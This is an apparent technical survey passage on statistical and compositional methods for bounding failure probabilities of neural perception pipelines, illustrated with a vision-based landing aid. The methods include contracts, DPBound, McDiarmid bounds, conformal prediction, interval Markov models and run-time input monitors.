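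Contracts are one way to organize such evidence. A contract is a claim that if a component's inputs satisfy some assumption, its outputs satisfy some guarantee. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) uses the union bound to combine contracts. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. The confidence levels multiply, provided the evidence for each contract is independent. For example, if each contract holds with probability at least 99.9% at 99% confidence, both hold with probability at least 99.8% at about 98% confidence.

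The main example from Vin and colleagues is a simulated emergency brake that uses the median of distance readings from a radar, a laser and a camera. The manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough and that the laser is accurate if the air is clear. The camera has no guarantee. The median is accurate whenever two of the readings are, so a proof covers wide cars in clear air and the team could focus its tests on the other conditions. Combining the proof with these tests gave a stronger guarantee than testing the whole system with the same computing budget. But the result relies on the manufacturers' guarantees and on an assumed braking performance, and the team leaves the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

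### Adding and multiplying worst-case errors

If every component has a hard error limit, the limits can be combined without any probabilities. Let e₁ be the largest error of the first component, and e₂ the largest error that the second adds by itself, whatever input it receives. The second component also amplifies errors in its input, by a factor of at most L₂, its Lipschitz constant. The error after both is then at most

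e₂ + L₂ · e₁,

and a third component makes it e₃ + L₃ · e₂ + L₃ · L₂ · e₁. Each component's own error adds to the total, and the amplification factors multiply.

The landing aid's altitude calculation is an example, here with invented error limits. The network measures the angle between the runway's sidelines to within 0.5 degrees, so e₁ = 0.5. The runway width in the database is accurate to 1%, which causes an altitude error of at most 2 metres at heights below 200 metres, so e₂ = 2. In that range, for a runway 30 metres wide, a one-degree error in the angle changes the calculated altitude by up to 23 metres. The total altitude error is therefore at most about 2 + 23 × 0.5, or 14 metres.

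The Lipschitz constant has to hold over the whole operating range. If the system also operates at heights up to 400 metres, L₂ rises to 93 metres per degree and e₂ to 4 metres, and the error limit becomes about 51 metres. That limit applies even at a height of 60 metres, where the real error can't reach 2 metres. A developer can avoid such a loose limit at low heights by calculating a separate one for each range of heights.

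A more basic difficulty is that neural networks rarely have hard error limits. Reeb and colleagues mention earlier work that bounds simulation errors in this way, and object that it assumes known Lipschitz constants and a uniform limit on each component's error. A developer can instead use a limit that the network exceeds only rarely, and add the probability of exceeding it to the failure probability. The method also ignores the possibility that errors partly cancel when estimates are averaged. If each of twelve successive altitude estimates can be 14 metres too high, the method assumes their average can be 14 metres too high as well.

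### How DPBound works

Reeb and colleagues developed DPBound at Bosch for systems whose components have been measured separately but never together. It requires a simulation of the whole system, real input and output measurements for each component, and either samples of the real system's inputs or a limit on how far those inputs differ from the simulated ones. It passes a distance between real and simulated distributions from one component to the next, rather than hard error limits.

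The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel k(x, y), a similarity score that is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart, such as exp(−(x − y)²/2). For distributions p and q,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are independent draws from p, y and y′ are independent draws from q, and E is the average. If p and q are the same, the three terms cancel. If p always gives 0 and q always gives 0.1, the MMD is about 0.1. If q always gives 1, it is 0.89, and however far apart the values are, it never exceeds √2, or 1.41.

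The calculation runs as follows:

1. Run the simulation and record the signals between its components.
2. Find an upper limit B on the MMD between the real and simulated inputs of the first component.
3. Take the component's validation data, a list of real inputs with their measured outputs, and give each pair a weight. The weights are at least zero and add up to 1.
4. Among all weights that keep the inputs within B of the simulated inputs, find those that move the outputs furthest from the simulated outputs. The resulting MMD is the limit for the next component.
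5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every component.
6. Among all distributions of the final output that lie within the last limit, find the one with the largest probability of exceeding the permitted threshold. That probability is the bound on the failure probability.

Step 4 accounts for both sources of error. If the real inputs might differ from the simulated ones, the worst-case weights concentrate on the inputs where the component does the most damage, much as the divergence bounds did for the whole system. If the inputs match but the component model is wrong, the measured outputs still differ from the simulated ones, and the distance includes that difference.

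A search for the worst weights can get stuck at a local maximum. The squared MMD contains products of weights, αᵥ · α_w, so Reeb and colleagues replace each product with a new variable and collect these variables in a matrix A. The problem becomes linear in A, except for the requirement that A equal ααᵀ. They relax this requirement to the condition that A − ααᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, which turns the search into a semidefinite program, a type of problem that standard software solves reliably. The relaxation adds candidates, which cannot lower the maximum, so the result is still an upper limit. In most of their cases, the relaxation did not raise the maximum. The method can handle roughly 1,000 validation samples per component, which produce about 500,000 unknowns.

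### When the DPBound result is a true bound

Reeb and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that the result is a true upper bound under three conditions. The validation inputs must cover all inputs that occur in the real system. If a component behaves randomly, the calculation must use its whole output distribution at each input, not a single measured output. Finally, the grid of output values in the last step must cover all outputs that occur.

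A finite data set can't meet the first condition exactly when inputs are continuous, so the guarantee holds only in the limit of ever denser data. The last step also assumes that, beyond the failure threshold, larger outputs are never more likely than smaller ones. A system with a separate group of severe failures could violate this assumption.

Reeb and colleagues tested DPBound on eight benchmark problems with one to five components, setting each threshold so that the true failure probability was 1%. They compared it with two other methods. One counts failures in the simulation and applies the Clopper-Pearson formula at 95% confidence. The other trains a second model of each component, called a surrogate, and uses the disagreement between the two simulations as a safety margin. The table shows how often each method gave a bound below the true 1%, out of 40 runs per row.

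| Simulated inputs | Component models | DPBound | Monte Carlo with Clopper-Pearson | Surrogate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 5% | 0% | 17.5% |
| Correct | Inaccurate | 0% | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| Biased | Correct | 0% | 67.5% | 70% |
| Biased | Inaccurate | 0% | 67.5% | 75% |

With biased inputs and inaccurate models, DPBound's bounds were never too low, but they averaged from about 13% to 93% across problems. A bound of 100% would never be too low either, so the zeros in the table partly reflect how loose the bounds are. The two invalid results in the first row came from a problem on which DPBound was unusually tight, with an average bound of 1.1%. The comparison also puts the other two methods at a disadvantage, because neither uses any information about the real inputs.

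The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is unsuitable for rare failures for the same reason as total variation distance. Moving a share m of all runs into the failure region changes the MMD by at most 1.41m, so a limit of B on the MMD is always compatible with a failure probability of about B/1.41. With 1,000 samples, the sampling error that Reeb and colleagues give for the MMD is roughly 0.07 at 99% confidence, so a developer who allows for all of it can't bound the failure probability below about 5%. A bound of one in a million would take over two trillion samples.

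Reeb and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are larger than safety-critical applications typically allow. They suggest using DPBound as a check before expensive real-world tests, or when only one component of an existing system changes. DPBound does not handle feedback loops, and they leave time-varying signals to future research.

### Small probabilities from independence

A different kind of bound gives very small probabilities from very little information. McDiarmid's inequality applies when the output depends on several independent inputs, each with a known range. Let Dₖ be the largest change in the output that changing input k alone can cause, and let D be the square root of the sum of the Dₖ². Let M be the margin, the distance from the mean output to the failure threshold. Then

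failure probability ≤ exp(−2M²/D²).

*Rigorous Verification, Validation, Uncertainty Quantification and Certification through Concentration-of-Measure Inequalities* (Lucas, Owhadi and Ortiz, 2008) uses the ratio M/D as a test for certification that doesn't depend on the shape of the input distributions. A failure probability of 1% requires a ratio of 1.52, one in 10,000 requires 2.15, and one in a million requires 2.63. Making the permitted probability 10,000 times smaller raises the required ratio by only 73%, whereas a direct test would need 10,000 times as many runs.

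Lucas and colleagues contrast this with the nearly 7 trillion tests that Hoeffding's inequality requires to demonstrate a failure probability of one in a million purely empirically. At the same confidence level, the zero-failure rule requires only about 14 million failure-free tests.

The inequality works well only if there are many independent inputs. The output can differ from its mean by at most the sum of the Dₖ, which for n inputs is at most √n · D. With six inputs or fewer, √n is below 2.63, so a system that passes the one-in-a-million test can't fail, which a simple worst-case calculation would also have shown.

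With many inputs, the gain is large. Suppose the output is the average of 540 independent errors, each between −5 and 5 stated standard deviations. One error can change the average by at most 10/540, so D is 0.43 and the required margin is 1.1 standard deviations. If errors instead persist for 18 frames at a time, an approach contains only 30 independent stretches. D then rises to 1.8 and the required margin to 4.8 standard deviations, close to the largest possible error of 5.

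In 2011, Topcu, Lucas, Owhadi and Ortiz published a modular version that avoids measuring the Dₖ on the whole system. *Hierarchical multiscale quantification of material uncertainty* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes this version and applies it to a metal plate. The method uses the modulus of continuity ω(δ), the largest change in a component's output when one input changes by at most δ. This generalizes the Lipschitz constant L, which gives the bound L · δ. When a component is steep only in places, ω(δ) can be much smaller than that bound.

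The calculation traces each input's effect through the system. Suppose varying one input over its whole range can change two intermediate signals by up to 2 and 3 units. If a change of 2 in the first signal can move the final output by up to 5, and a change of 3 in the second can move it by up to 4, the input's total effect is at most 9. Topcu and colleagues proved that limits calculated this way are never smaller than the true Dₖ if the system has no loops. Each component has to be examined over the whole range of signals that can reach it, so the distribution of those signals doesn't matter.

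Liu and colleagues calculated how deeply a steel ball travelling at 200 metres per second dents a magnesium plate when the strengths of the single crystals are uncertain. They analysed the link from crystals to bulk material separately from the link from bulk material to impact. The results also showed which intermediate quantity passed on most of the uncertainty. But the genetic algorithm they used to search for the largest changes may stop short of the true maximum, and too small a Dₖ would make the bound invalid.

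The margin M also depends on the mean output of the whole system, which component tests don't measure, but estimating a mean takes few runs. With 100 full runs and 99% confidence, the uncertainty in the mean is at most 0.15D, which raises the required ratio for one in a million from 2.63 to 2.78.

### The tightest bound for given information

McDiarmid's inequality doesn't fully use the facts it requires. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues, 2010) instead computes the bound by optimization, finding the highest failure probability among all combinations of system and input distribution that fit the known facts. No method can guarantee a lower failure probability without more information, because the worst combination might be the real one.

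Suppose we know only that an output lies between 0 and 1 and has a mean of 0.01, and that the system fails at 0.5 or above. The worst distribution puts as much probability as possible at 0.5 and the rest at 0, so the failure probability is at most 0.01/0.5, or 2%. Owhadi and colleagues prove that, for many kinds of information, the worst case in larger problems also occurs at distributions with only a few possible values, so a computer doesn't have to search through all distributions.

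The paper's main example is a small steel ball fired at a steel plate, where failure means not making a hole. The plate's thickness, the angle of impact and the ball's speed vary independently within known ranges, and the mean area of the hole is between 5.5 and 7.5 square millimetres.

| Information used | Bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| Largest effect of each input, by McDiarmid's inequality | 66.4% |
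| The same information, used optimally | 43.7% |
| Exact formula for the area of the hole | 37.9% |
| Exact formula, and the angle is always 30 degrees | 28.0% |
| Exact formula and exact input distributions | 3.8% |

Better mathematics lowers the bound from 66.4% to 43.7%, but most of the remaining gap is due to missing information about the inputs. If the permitted failure probability were 10%, the information in the fourth row would not show whether the system is safe, because both safe and unsafe systems fit it. In that case, Owhadi and colleagues recommend choosing the next experiment whose possible results would best separate the safe systems from the unsafe ones.

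The optimal bound can also show that some measurements are pointless. For two inputs with effects D₁ = 4 and D₂ = 1 and a margin of 2, the optimal bound is 1 − 2/4 = 50%. Reducing D₂ to zero leaves it at 50%, because the worst case involves only the first input. McDiarmid's inequality gives a bound of 62%, which would fall slightly if D₂ were zero, and this could wrongly be taken as a reason to measure the second input's effect. In the steel example, a smaller effect of the angle would also not lower the 43.7% bound.

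The optimization is difficult to solve for a real pipeline. The bounds in the last three rows come from numerical calculations, and for the third and fourth rows, Owhadi and colleagues have no proof that the search always finds the maximum.

### Passing prediction sets through a program

When a network feeds conventional software whose code is known, conformal prediction is a more direct method. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction*, Ramalingam, Park and Bastani (2024) replace each network output with a prediction set that contains the true value with a chosen probability. They then run the program on the whole set using abstract interpretation, which calculates with ranges of values instead of single values. If the network's set contains the true value, the program's output set contains the correct result.

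For the landing aid, suppose the angle between the sidelines lies between 8.08 and 9.08 degrees with 99% probability. For a runway 30 metres wide, the altitude is then between 189 and 212 metres with at least 99% probability. If the program uses six such intervals, the union bound guarantees the result with only 94% probability, so a developer who wants 99% has to divide the permitted 1% chance of error among the six intervals.

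The prediction sets tend to grow with each step, because ranges calculated separately allow combinations that never occur together. Ramalingam and colleagues therefore also calibrate some intermediate results directly and keep only the values that appear in both sets. In one example, a program counts the people near the left edge of a photograph, where there are two but the detector finds only one. Running the program on the prediction sets gives a range of 1 to 3, and calibrating the count directly gives 0 to 2, so the combined set is 1 or 2. Direct calibration requires the complete program and the true count for each calibration image, which loses some of the advantage of testing components separately.

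Chains of several networks show the same trade-off. Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, studied three language models that find names in a text, link them to a database and classify them. Calibrating each stage separately for 90% coverage gave 86.5% for all three together. Dividing the permitted 10% error among the stages raised this to 93.4%. Kotte's method, which calibrates the largest of the three scores for each text, reached 96.4%, but it needs texts that have passed through all three stages. With a target of 80%, it reached only 76.6%, compared with 88.7% for dividing the error. *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* (2025) separates the errors of the two stages, so that a developer can see which stage to retrain after a shift.

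### Choosing a method

The methods differ mainly in the information they need, and each is loose for a different reason.

| Method | Information required | Main reason for looseness |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | A probability for each contract under the conditions of the assembled system | Adds up failure probabilities even if the failures coincide |
| Lipschitz constants | A hard error limit and a largest amplification for each component | Every error takes its worst value at once |
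| DPBound | A full simulation, measurements of each component, and samples of real inputs or a limit on their difference | Small distances between distributions still allow many failures |
| Modular McDiarmid | Independent inputs, their ranges, the response of each component and the mean output | Ignores the shape of the distributions and adds up effects along all paths |
| Optimal uncertainty quantification | Any facts that can be written as constraints | None beyond the missing information, if the optimization can be solved |
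| Compositional conformal prediction | Program code and labelled calibration data from the operating distribution | Ranges widen at each step |

Only the McDiarmid bounds can support a failure probability of one in a million from relatively few measurements, and they do so by assuming that the inputs are independent and have hard limits. Independence is hard to justify for the landing aid because its network's errors are persistent. The other methods can't establish such a low probability from a few thousand measurements unless most of the bound comes from a proof or a hard limit. If the developer can run the full system some of the time, pairing those runs with simulated ones gives a better estimate of ordinary performance than any bound in the table.

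The landing aid needs these methods less than a system assembled from several suppliers' parts would. Its converter and filter are known software, so a simulation can run them directly, and the developer doesn't need to bound their behaviour. The mismatch arises between the detector, the tracker and the extractor. The developer can remove much of it by testing the extractor on the crops that the detector and tracker produce from recorded flights. After retraining the detector, the developer has to repeat that test, even if the extractor hasn't changed.

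## Guarantees when outputs change later inputs

A component's inputs can also change without retraining. If an autopilot follows the landing aid's guidance, every error in that guidance moves the aircraft and so changes the images that follow. This is closed-loop operation, and it also occurs when a pilot follows the guidance.

### Why a guarantee for each frame is not enough

Suppose an aircraft is 200 metres above a runway 30 metres wide, and the network estimates the angle between the sidelines as one degree too wide. On a recorded approach, the altitude estimate is 21 metres too low, but the error does not affect later inputs. But an autopilot using the estimate to hold 200 metres climbs until the estimate is 200. The aircraft is then at 226 metres, where the same angle error makes the estimate 26 metres too low.

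The aircraft has also left its usual path, and the test set may contain few images from its new position. A guarantee calibrated on recorded approaches doesn't cover those images. The pipeline itself causes this shift, so it can happen even at an airport and in weather conditions that the developer has tested thoroughly.

In a long run, the error can also exceed its limit at any of many steps. If the limit holds with probability 99.9% at each of 1,000 steps, the union bound on the probability of at least one failure is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which guarantees nothing. The true probability is 63% if the steps are independent, but only 0.1% if the same runs fail at every step. To guarantee the whole run with 95% probability using the union bound, the developer can allow each step a failure probability of only 0.05/1,000, or one in 20,000. Conformal prediction then needs at least 19,999 calibration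 runs to give any finite limit.

### Counting one run as one sample

Whole-trajectory calibration gives each run a single score, its largest error at any step, and applies conformal prediction to these scores. The errors within a run can depend on each other in any way, because the method doesn't treat them as separate samples. A finite error limit with a 95% guarantee requires at least 19 runs, however many steps each run has. Bounding the probability of rare failures still takes many runs, because each complete run counts as one sample.

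*Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) applies this to a simulated vehicle that steers between round obstacles. The vehicle measures only its position, with noise, and a simple filter estimates its full state. Jahanshahi and Chen made 500 runs, recorded the estimation error every 0.02 seconds, and took the 476th smallest score, 0.0742, as the error limit. To cover the moments between samples, they used a bound on how fast the error can grow, which adds about 0.0003 to the limit. The controller treats every obstacle as larger by this margin, so the vehicle's true position stays clear as long as the error stays within the limit.

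This is circular because the error limit affects how the controller steers, and the steering affects the runs that the limit has to cover. Jahanshahi and Chen repeat the calibration until the limit stops changing. In their example, repeating it makes no difference because the control input affects the true state and the estimate equally, so it cancels out of the error. With a camera, the input would not cancel, because the network's error depends on where the vehicle is.

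*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) studies a case where the change of controller does matter. A simulated car has to overtake a slower car while another approaches. A basic controller ignores the other vehicles, and a learned safety controller takes over when a learned estimate of the safety margin falls to zero. The researchers measured how much this estimate overstated safety in 10,000 states, then made the safety controller take over earlier to compensate. But an earlier takeover puts the car in situations that the safety controller rarely met in training. At one setting, the researchers ran 50 trials with each of five trained models. With four of the models, the car collided or left the road in 2% to 8% of trials. With the fifth, which had the largest added margin, it did so in 22%.

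Tabbara and colleagues therefore add a final test. They freeze the complete policy, run it from random starting points and count the failures. This count gives the same upper limit on the failure probability as the Clopper-Pearson formula. For example, two failures in 50 runs put the probability below about 12% at 95% confidence.

Both guarantees apply only to the system and conditions that produced the runs. They require the same network, filter, controller and safety margins, sampling interval, run length, and distribution of starting points and surroundings. A developer who adjusts the autopilot has to fly or simulate new approaches with the adjusted autopilot engaged, because old recordings show the path that the old autopilot flew.

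### Covering every position in a room

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, make the calibration independent of the controller. Their four-legged robot has to cross a room without hitting any chairs. A pre-trained network draws three-dimensional boxes around the chairs it detects, and a planner steers through the remaining space. The calibration works as follows:

1. Collect rooms in which the true positions of the chairs are known. The team simulated 400 rooms of 8 by 8 metres, with one to five chairs in each.
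2. In each room, run the network from the same 2,000 positions.
3. Find the smallest amount by which all the boxes have to grow on every side to cover the visible chairs from every position. This is the room's score.
4. Take a high quantile of the 400 scores and enlarge every box by that amount in use.

Each room counts as one sample, and its score is the worst case over the robot's positions. With the chosen probability, here 85%, the boxes in a new room therefore cover the visible chairs from all these positions at once, whatever route the robot follows and however many steps it takes. The developer can change the planner without recalibrating. Dixit and colleagues also want 99% confidence that the 85% coverage holds for the calibration set actually drawn, so they use roughly the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st.

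The resulting enlargement was 0.75 metres on every side, enough to block many paths. The robot recovers much of this space as it moves, by treating space as occupied only if it is inside the boxes from every view so far. This adds no risk, because if the boxes from every view contain the chairs, so does their overlap. The planner treats hidden areas as unknown and avoids any state from which a collision would be inevitable.

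For comparison, the team calibrated the same network on the average over rooms and positions, which gave an enlargement of only 0.05 metres. They tested both versions in 100 new simulated rooms with two planner settings. A miss means the robot at some point mistook part of a chair for free space. The guarantee allows misses in up to 15% of rooms.

| Calibration | Planner's weight on reaching the goal | Rooms with a miss | Rooms with a collision |
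|---|---|---|---|
| Average over positions | 1 | 54% | 14% |
| Average over positions | 10 | 64% | 2% |
| Worst case over positions | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Worst case over positions | 10 | 2% | 0% |

With the higher weight, the robot visited a less typical mix of positions. The averaged version then missed chairs more often, although it happened to have fewer collisions.

On a real robot in 30 arrangements of chairs, the worst-case version was safe in 27 trials (90%), while the averaged version missed a chair in every trial and collided in half. The comparison is convincing, but 30 trials are only enough to show that the worst-case version's failure probability is below 24% at 95% confidence. Strictly speaking, the guarantee also did not apply to the real rooms, because they contained four to eight chairs, more than most of the calibration rooms.

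The method still assumes that new rooms follow the same distribution as the calibration rooms, that obstacles stand still, and that the robot's position is known. "Every position" means the 2,000 tested positions, which are about 18 centimetres apart on average.

Retraining the network leaves fewer rooms for calibration. When 200 of the 400 rooms were used for retraining, the enlargement fell to 0.64 metres and the robot reached its goal in 94% of tests. When 300 were used, leaving only 100 for calibration, the enlargement rose to 0.93 metres and the success rate fell to 76%.

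A landing aid could treat each runway, together with its weather and light, as a room. But Daedalean gathered its images at only 14 airports. Even if it had kept all 14 airports out of training, they would be too few to give a finite limit for a miss rate below one in 15.

### Error limits that depend on the state

If a network is inaccurate in only a few states, a single worst-case limit on its error is looser than necessary in the rest. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides the system's possible states into regions and gives each region its own limit. The paper tests this on mountain car, a standard control problem in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth in a valley to get up a hill. A network estimates the car's position from an image, and the controller receives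 the true speed. Blurring the images made the network's errors much larger at some positions than at others.

For each run and region, the score is the largest error while the car was in that region. With M regions and a permitted miss rate of α for the whole run, each region gets α/M, because the union bound adds up miss rates over regions instead of time steps. With α at 5%, using 7 regions instead of 90 time steps raises the permitted miss rate for each limit from 0.06% to 0.7% and reduces the minimum number of calibration runs from 1,799 to 139.

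Reachability analysis turns these error limits into a guarantee about the car's motion. It starts with the set of all permitted starting states. It then uses the error limits to calculate every position estimate the controller might receive, then every command that might follow, and then a set that contains every state the car could reach at the next step. Repeating this calculation 90 times produces sets that contain the car's whole path with at least 95% probability. If none of them includes an unsafe state, the run is safe with at least that probability.

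The calculated sets are always somewhat too large, and any excess carries over to later steps. A search algorithm therefore chooses the region boundaries to keep the limits tight early in the run and where the car spends the most time. Of 4,000 simulated runs, the team used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the limits and 2,000 for testing.

Waite and colleagues compared their method with one that optimizes a separate error limit for each time step. Their widest set measured 0.115, about half the other method's 0.225. The same team's longer study, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025), gave the other method more tuning data, which reduced its widest set to 0.177.

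| Error limits | Total width of the 90 sets | Widest set | Computing time | Test runs within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per time step | 5.508 | 0.177 | 48 hours | 94.2% |
| 2 regions | 9.845 | 0.456 | 116 hours | 95.1% |
| 4 regions | 5.266 | 0.168 | 107 hours | 95.4% |
| 7 regions | 4.360 | 0.115 | 256 hours | 95.2% |

Compared with this stronger baseline, using seven regions reduces the total width by 21% and the width of the widest set by 35%. The calculation takes five times as long, because a set that crosses a boundary between regions splits into branches that the software must follow separately. Geng and colleagues merge similar branches to limit their number. They also let the permitted miss rate vary between regions, but with seven regions this made almost no difference.

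The controller has to stay the same here too, even though the limits depend on the state. Each score is the largest error during a run's visits to a region, and another controller might stay there longer or pass through a part of it where errors are larger. Waite and colleagues leave calibration with data from a different controller or a simulator to future work.

### Interval Markov models

Reachability analysis allows for the worst error at every step, however unlikely the combination. A Markov model also accounts for how likely each error is. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, by Peper, Miao and colleagues, describes how to build such a model from measured errors.

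The method divides the possible states into cells. The tester places the system in each cell, records the network's errors there, sorts them into bins and calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability that an error falls in each bin. The known controller and dynamics determine which cells can come next for each error. The result is an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities. A model checker then finds the lowest success probability these ranges allow, which is 1 − β.

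Because the tester collects data in every cell, the model includes the perception errors in any cell they might steer the system into. If the controller changes, the developer can rebuild the transitions and repeat the calculation without collecting new images.

The model assumes that successive errors are independent once the cell is known. The landing aid's errors persist for about 3 seconds, so it would underestimate how often similar errors follow one another. The developer could make the persistent error part of the state, but this would multiply the number of cells.

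The published algorithm divides α, the permitted chance that the model is wrong, among the error bins of each cell, but not among the cells. Guaranteeing a whole model of 576 cells with 95% confidence would require dividing α by 576 as well, which would widen the intervals and lower the guaranteed success probability.

### Checking whether a new environment fits the model

Peper and colleagues then ask whether the model still holds in a new environment, such as one with different lighting. They collect new errors there. For each cell, they use Bayesian statistics to estimate how likely the new error probabilities are to lie within the model's intervals.

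This example uses invented counts for a cell where errors are either small or large. In the original environment, 5 of 100 errors were large, which gives a 95% interval of 1.6% to 11.3% for the probability of a large error. Before seeing new data, the tester considers every value of this probability equally likely. The table shows how likely the true value is to lie in the interval after the tester has seen 100 new images.

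| Large errors in 100 new images | Probability that the cell fits the model |
|---|---|
| 5 | 97% |
| 8 | 82% |
| 15 | 10% |

If 1 − γ is the probability that the whole new environment fits, the result is a nested guarantee:

with probability at least 1 − γ, the new environment is one in which a run succeeds with probability at least 1 − β.

The inner probability refers to future runs, and the outer one measures how strongly the data support the claim about the environment. If 1 − γ is 78% and 1 − β is 58%, the chance that the next run succeeds is at least 0.78 × 0.58, or 45%. The level α no longer appears, but it affects both numbers. A smaller α widens the intervals, which lets more environments fit the model but lowers the guaranteed success probability.

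In the first case study, a simulated agent crosses a 12-by-12-unit square to reach a target whose position it can only estimate. With 200 estimates in each of 576 cells, the guaranteed success probability was 69% from the far corner and 84% from a point near the target. The agent always succeeded in test runs without a shift, so the bound is loose. The bound also depends heavily on cell size. In a separate comparison, reducing the cell width from 1 to 0.75 units raised the guarantee from 4% to 70%.

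The Bayesian check gave values of 65% to 78% for four data sets from the original environment, and zero for ten environments with a constant bias in the estimates. This was an easy test, because even the mildest of the ten biases reduced the success rate to about 50%. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they were not sure whether those environments fitted the model, but a developer most needs the check for such shifts.

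The second case study uses a version of mountain car with noisy images, 1,008 cells and 100 images per cell. The model guarantees a 99.9% chance of reaching the goal from two states close to the top of the hill. In one of them, the car is at full speed and about four steps from the goal. The reachability analysis by Geng and colleagues starts at the bottom of the valley and covers 90 steps, which is a much harder task. Peper and colleagues name scalability as the main limitation of their method.

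The reported 1 − γ is the median over all cells, so up to half of the cells may fit less well. The nested guarantee requires all cells to fit at once, and the probability of that can't be higher than the worst cell's probability. Peper and colleagues prefer the median because cells with little data give very low values. The median is useful for telling environments apart, but it can't be used as the 1 − γ in the guarantee.

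### Errors that vary within a cell

Cleaveland and colleagues' conservative perception models for an emergency brake are also interval Markov models, but they address a problem that Peper and colleagues leave open. Suppose a detector finds an obstacle 90% of the time at one edge of a cell and 70% at the other. Detections across the whole cell average about 80%, and with enough data the interval around that average excludes both 70% and 90%. In closed loop, the controller may always bring the car into the cell at the worse edge, where the model would overestimate the detection rate.

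Cleaveland and colleagues prevent this by widening each interval according to a curve fitted by logistic regression. They model the perception system separately from the controller and the car's motion, then combine the two models. They prove that the combined model never overstates safety if each part covers everything its real counterpart can do. Their detector reports only whether there is an obstacle, which is a simpler output than the landing aid's. The method has no check for a new environment, but a developer could apply the Bayesian check to the widened intervals.

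### What each method assumes

All five methods need new data when the network changes. They differ mainly in what they assume about errors and in what happens when the controller changes.

| Method | One sample | Main assumptions | After a change of controller | In a new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-trajectory calibration | A complete run | New runs come from the same closed-loop process | New runs | New runs |
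| Perceive with Confidence | A room | Obstacles stand still, and the robot knows its position | No recalibration if the new planner is safe and uses the tested positions | New rooms, if they follow a different distribution |
| State-dependent limits | A complete run, with a score for each region | The dynamics are known, and new runs come from the same process | New runs and a new calculation | New runs and a new calculation |
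| Interval Markov model | One estimate in a cell | The dynamics are known, and errors depend only on the cell | New calculation only | Bayesian check, then new data if the model doesn't fit |
| Conservative perception model | One detection result in a cell | The dynamics are known, and the fitted curve captures the variation within cells | New calculation only | New detection data |

For a landing aid whose autopilot is still under development, the Markov models reduce flight testing the most, but their assumption about successive errors is the hardest to defend. Once the design is final, whole-trajectory calibration is safer because it allows any dependence between errors within a run. Its guarantee is limited by the number of landing approaches. With 500 approaches, it can't guarantee a miss rate below one in 501, even with the largest observed error as the bound.

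## Checking in operation that the assumptions still hold

Every guarantee so far assumes that approaches in service resemble the tested ones, or differ from them only by a limited amount. A run-time monitor works alongside the pipeline to check this, and rejects an input or withdraws the guidance when something looks wrong.

### What a monitor adds to the guarantee

Call an approach familiar if it comes from the distribution that the tests covered, and unfamiliar otherwise. If the pipeline gives no guidance after an alarm, then

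failure probability ≤ P(familiar, accepted and wrong) + P(unfamiliar) × P(accepted | unfamiliar).

Tests can bound the failures on familiar approaches. The network's accuracy on unfamiliar approaches is unknown, so the bound counts every unfamiliar approach that the monitor misses as a failure.

Suppose that 1 approach in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the monitor misses 5% of those. These misses add 0.001 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ to the bound. Meeting a target of one in a million would require the monitor to miss at most 0.1% of unfamiliar approaches, even if the network never failed on familiar ones.

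Cima and colleagues want developers to quantify the probability that unfamiliar data go undetected. By the zero-failure rule, showing that this miss rate is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 unfamiliar approaches without a miss. If 1 in 1,000 approaches is unfamiliar, an operator would need about 3 million approaches to encounter that many, which is as many as a direct test requires. A developer can collect unfamiliar examples on purpose, but the measured miss rate then applies only to the kinds collected.

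An alarm must also lead to a safe response. In the hazard analysis by Balduzzi and colleagues, an alarm reduces the severity of wrong guidance from major or catastrophic to minor, because a pilot can land visually and an autonomous aircraft can go around or use another landing system. They therefore assign the monitoring function the same assurance level as the guidance, which is level C with a pilot and level A without one.

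### The landing aid's detector

Some of the landing aid's checks are conventional software. Satellite navigation and inertial sensors show roughly whether the aircraft is within the operating limits, and simple formulas check the image's brightness, contrast and sharpness. Cima and colleagues warn that brightening a dark image can bring it back into the permitted range without restoring the lost information.

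Another check uses the networks' own uncertainty. It divides each entry of the four networks' combined covariance matrix by the typical standard deviations, on training images, of the two outputs that the entry relates, then reduces the result to a single score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector rejects the image. Balduzzi and colleagues give results for three thresholds, each a multiple of the 99th percentile of the scores on training images.

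| Threshold | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.953 | 0.991 |
| 0.66 (chosen) | 0.964 | 0.986 |
| 1.06 | 0.991 | 0.876 |

The figures in the table make sense only if valid runway images are the positive class, although the accompanying text treats unfamiliar inputs as positive. Recall in the table rises with the threshold, but a higher threshold rejects fewer images, so it can't increase the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector catches. On this reading, the detector accepted 96.4% of valid images at the chosen setting, and 1.4% of the images it accepted were unfamiliar.

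The miss rate for unfamiliar images therefore depends on the mix of test images and is not 3.6%. It would be 1.4% if the test had as many unfamiliar images as valid ones, and 7% if it had a fifth as many. At the threshold in the last row of the table, the detector accepted about 14 unfamiliar images for every 100 valid ones in the test, so the test had at least that many. The miss rate at the chosen setting was then at most about 10%.

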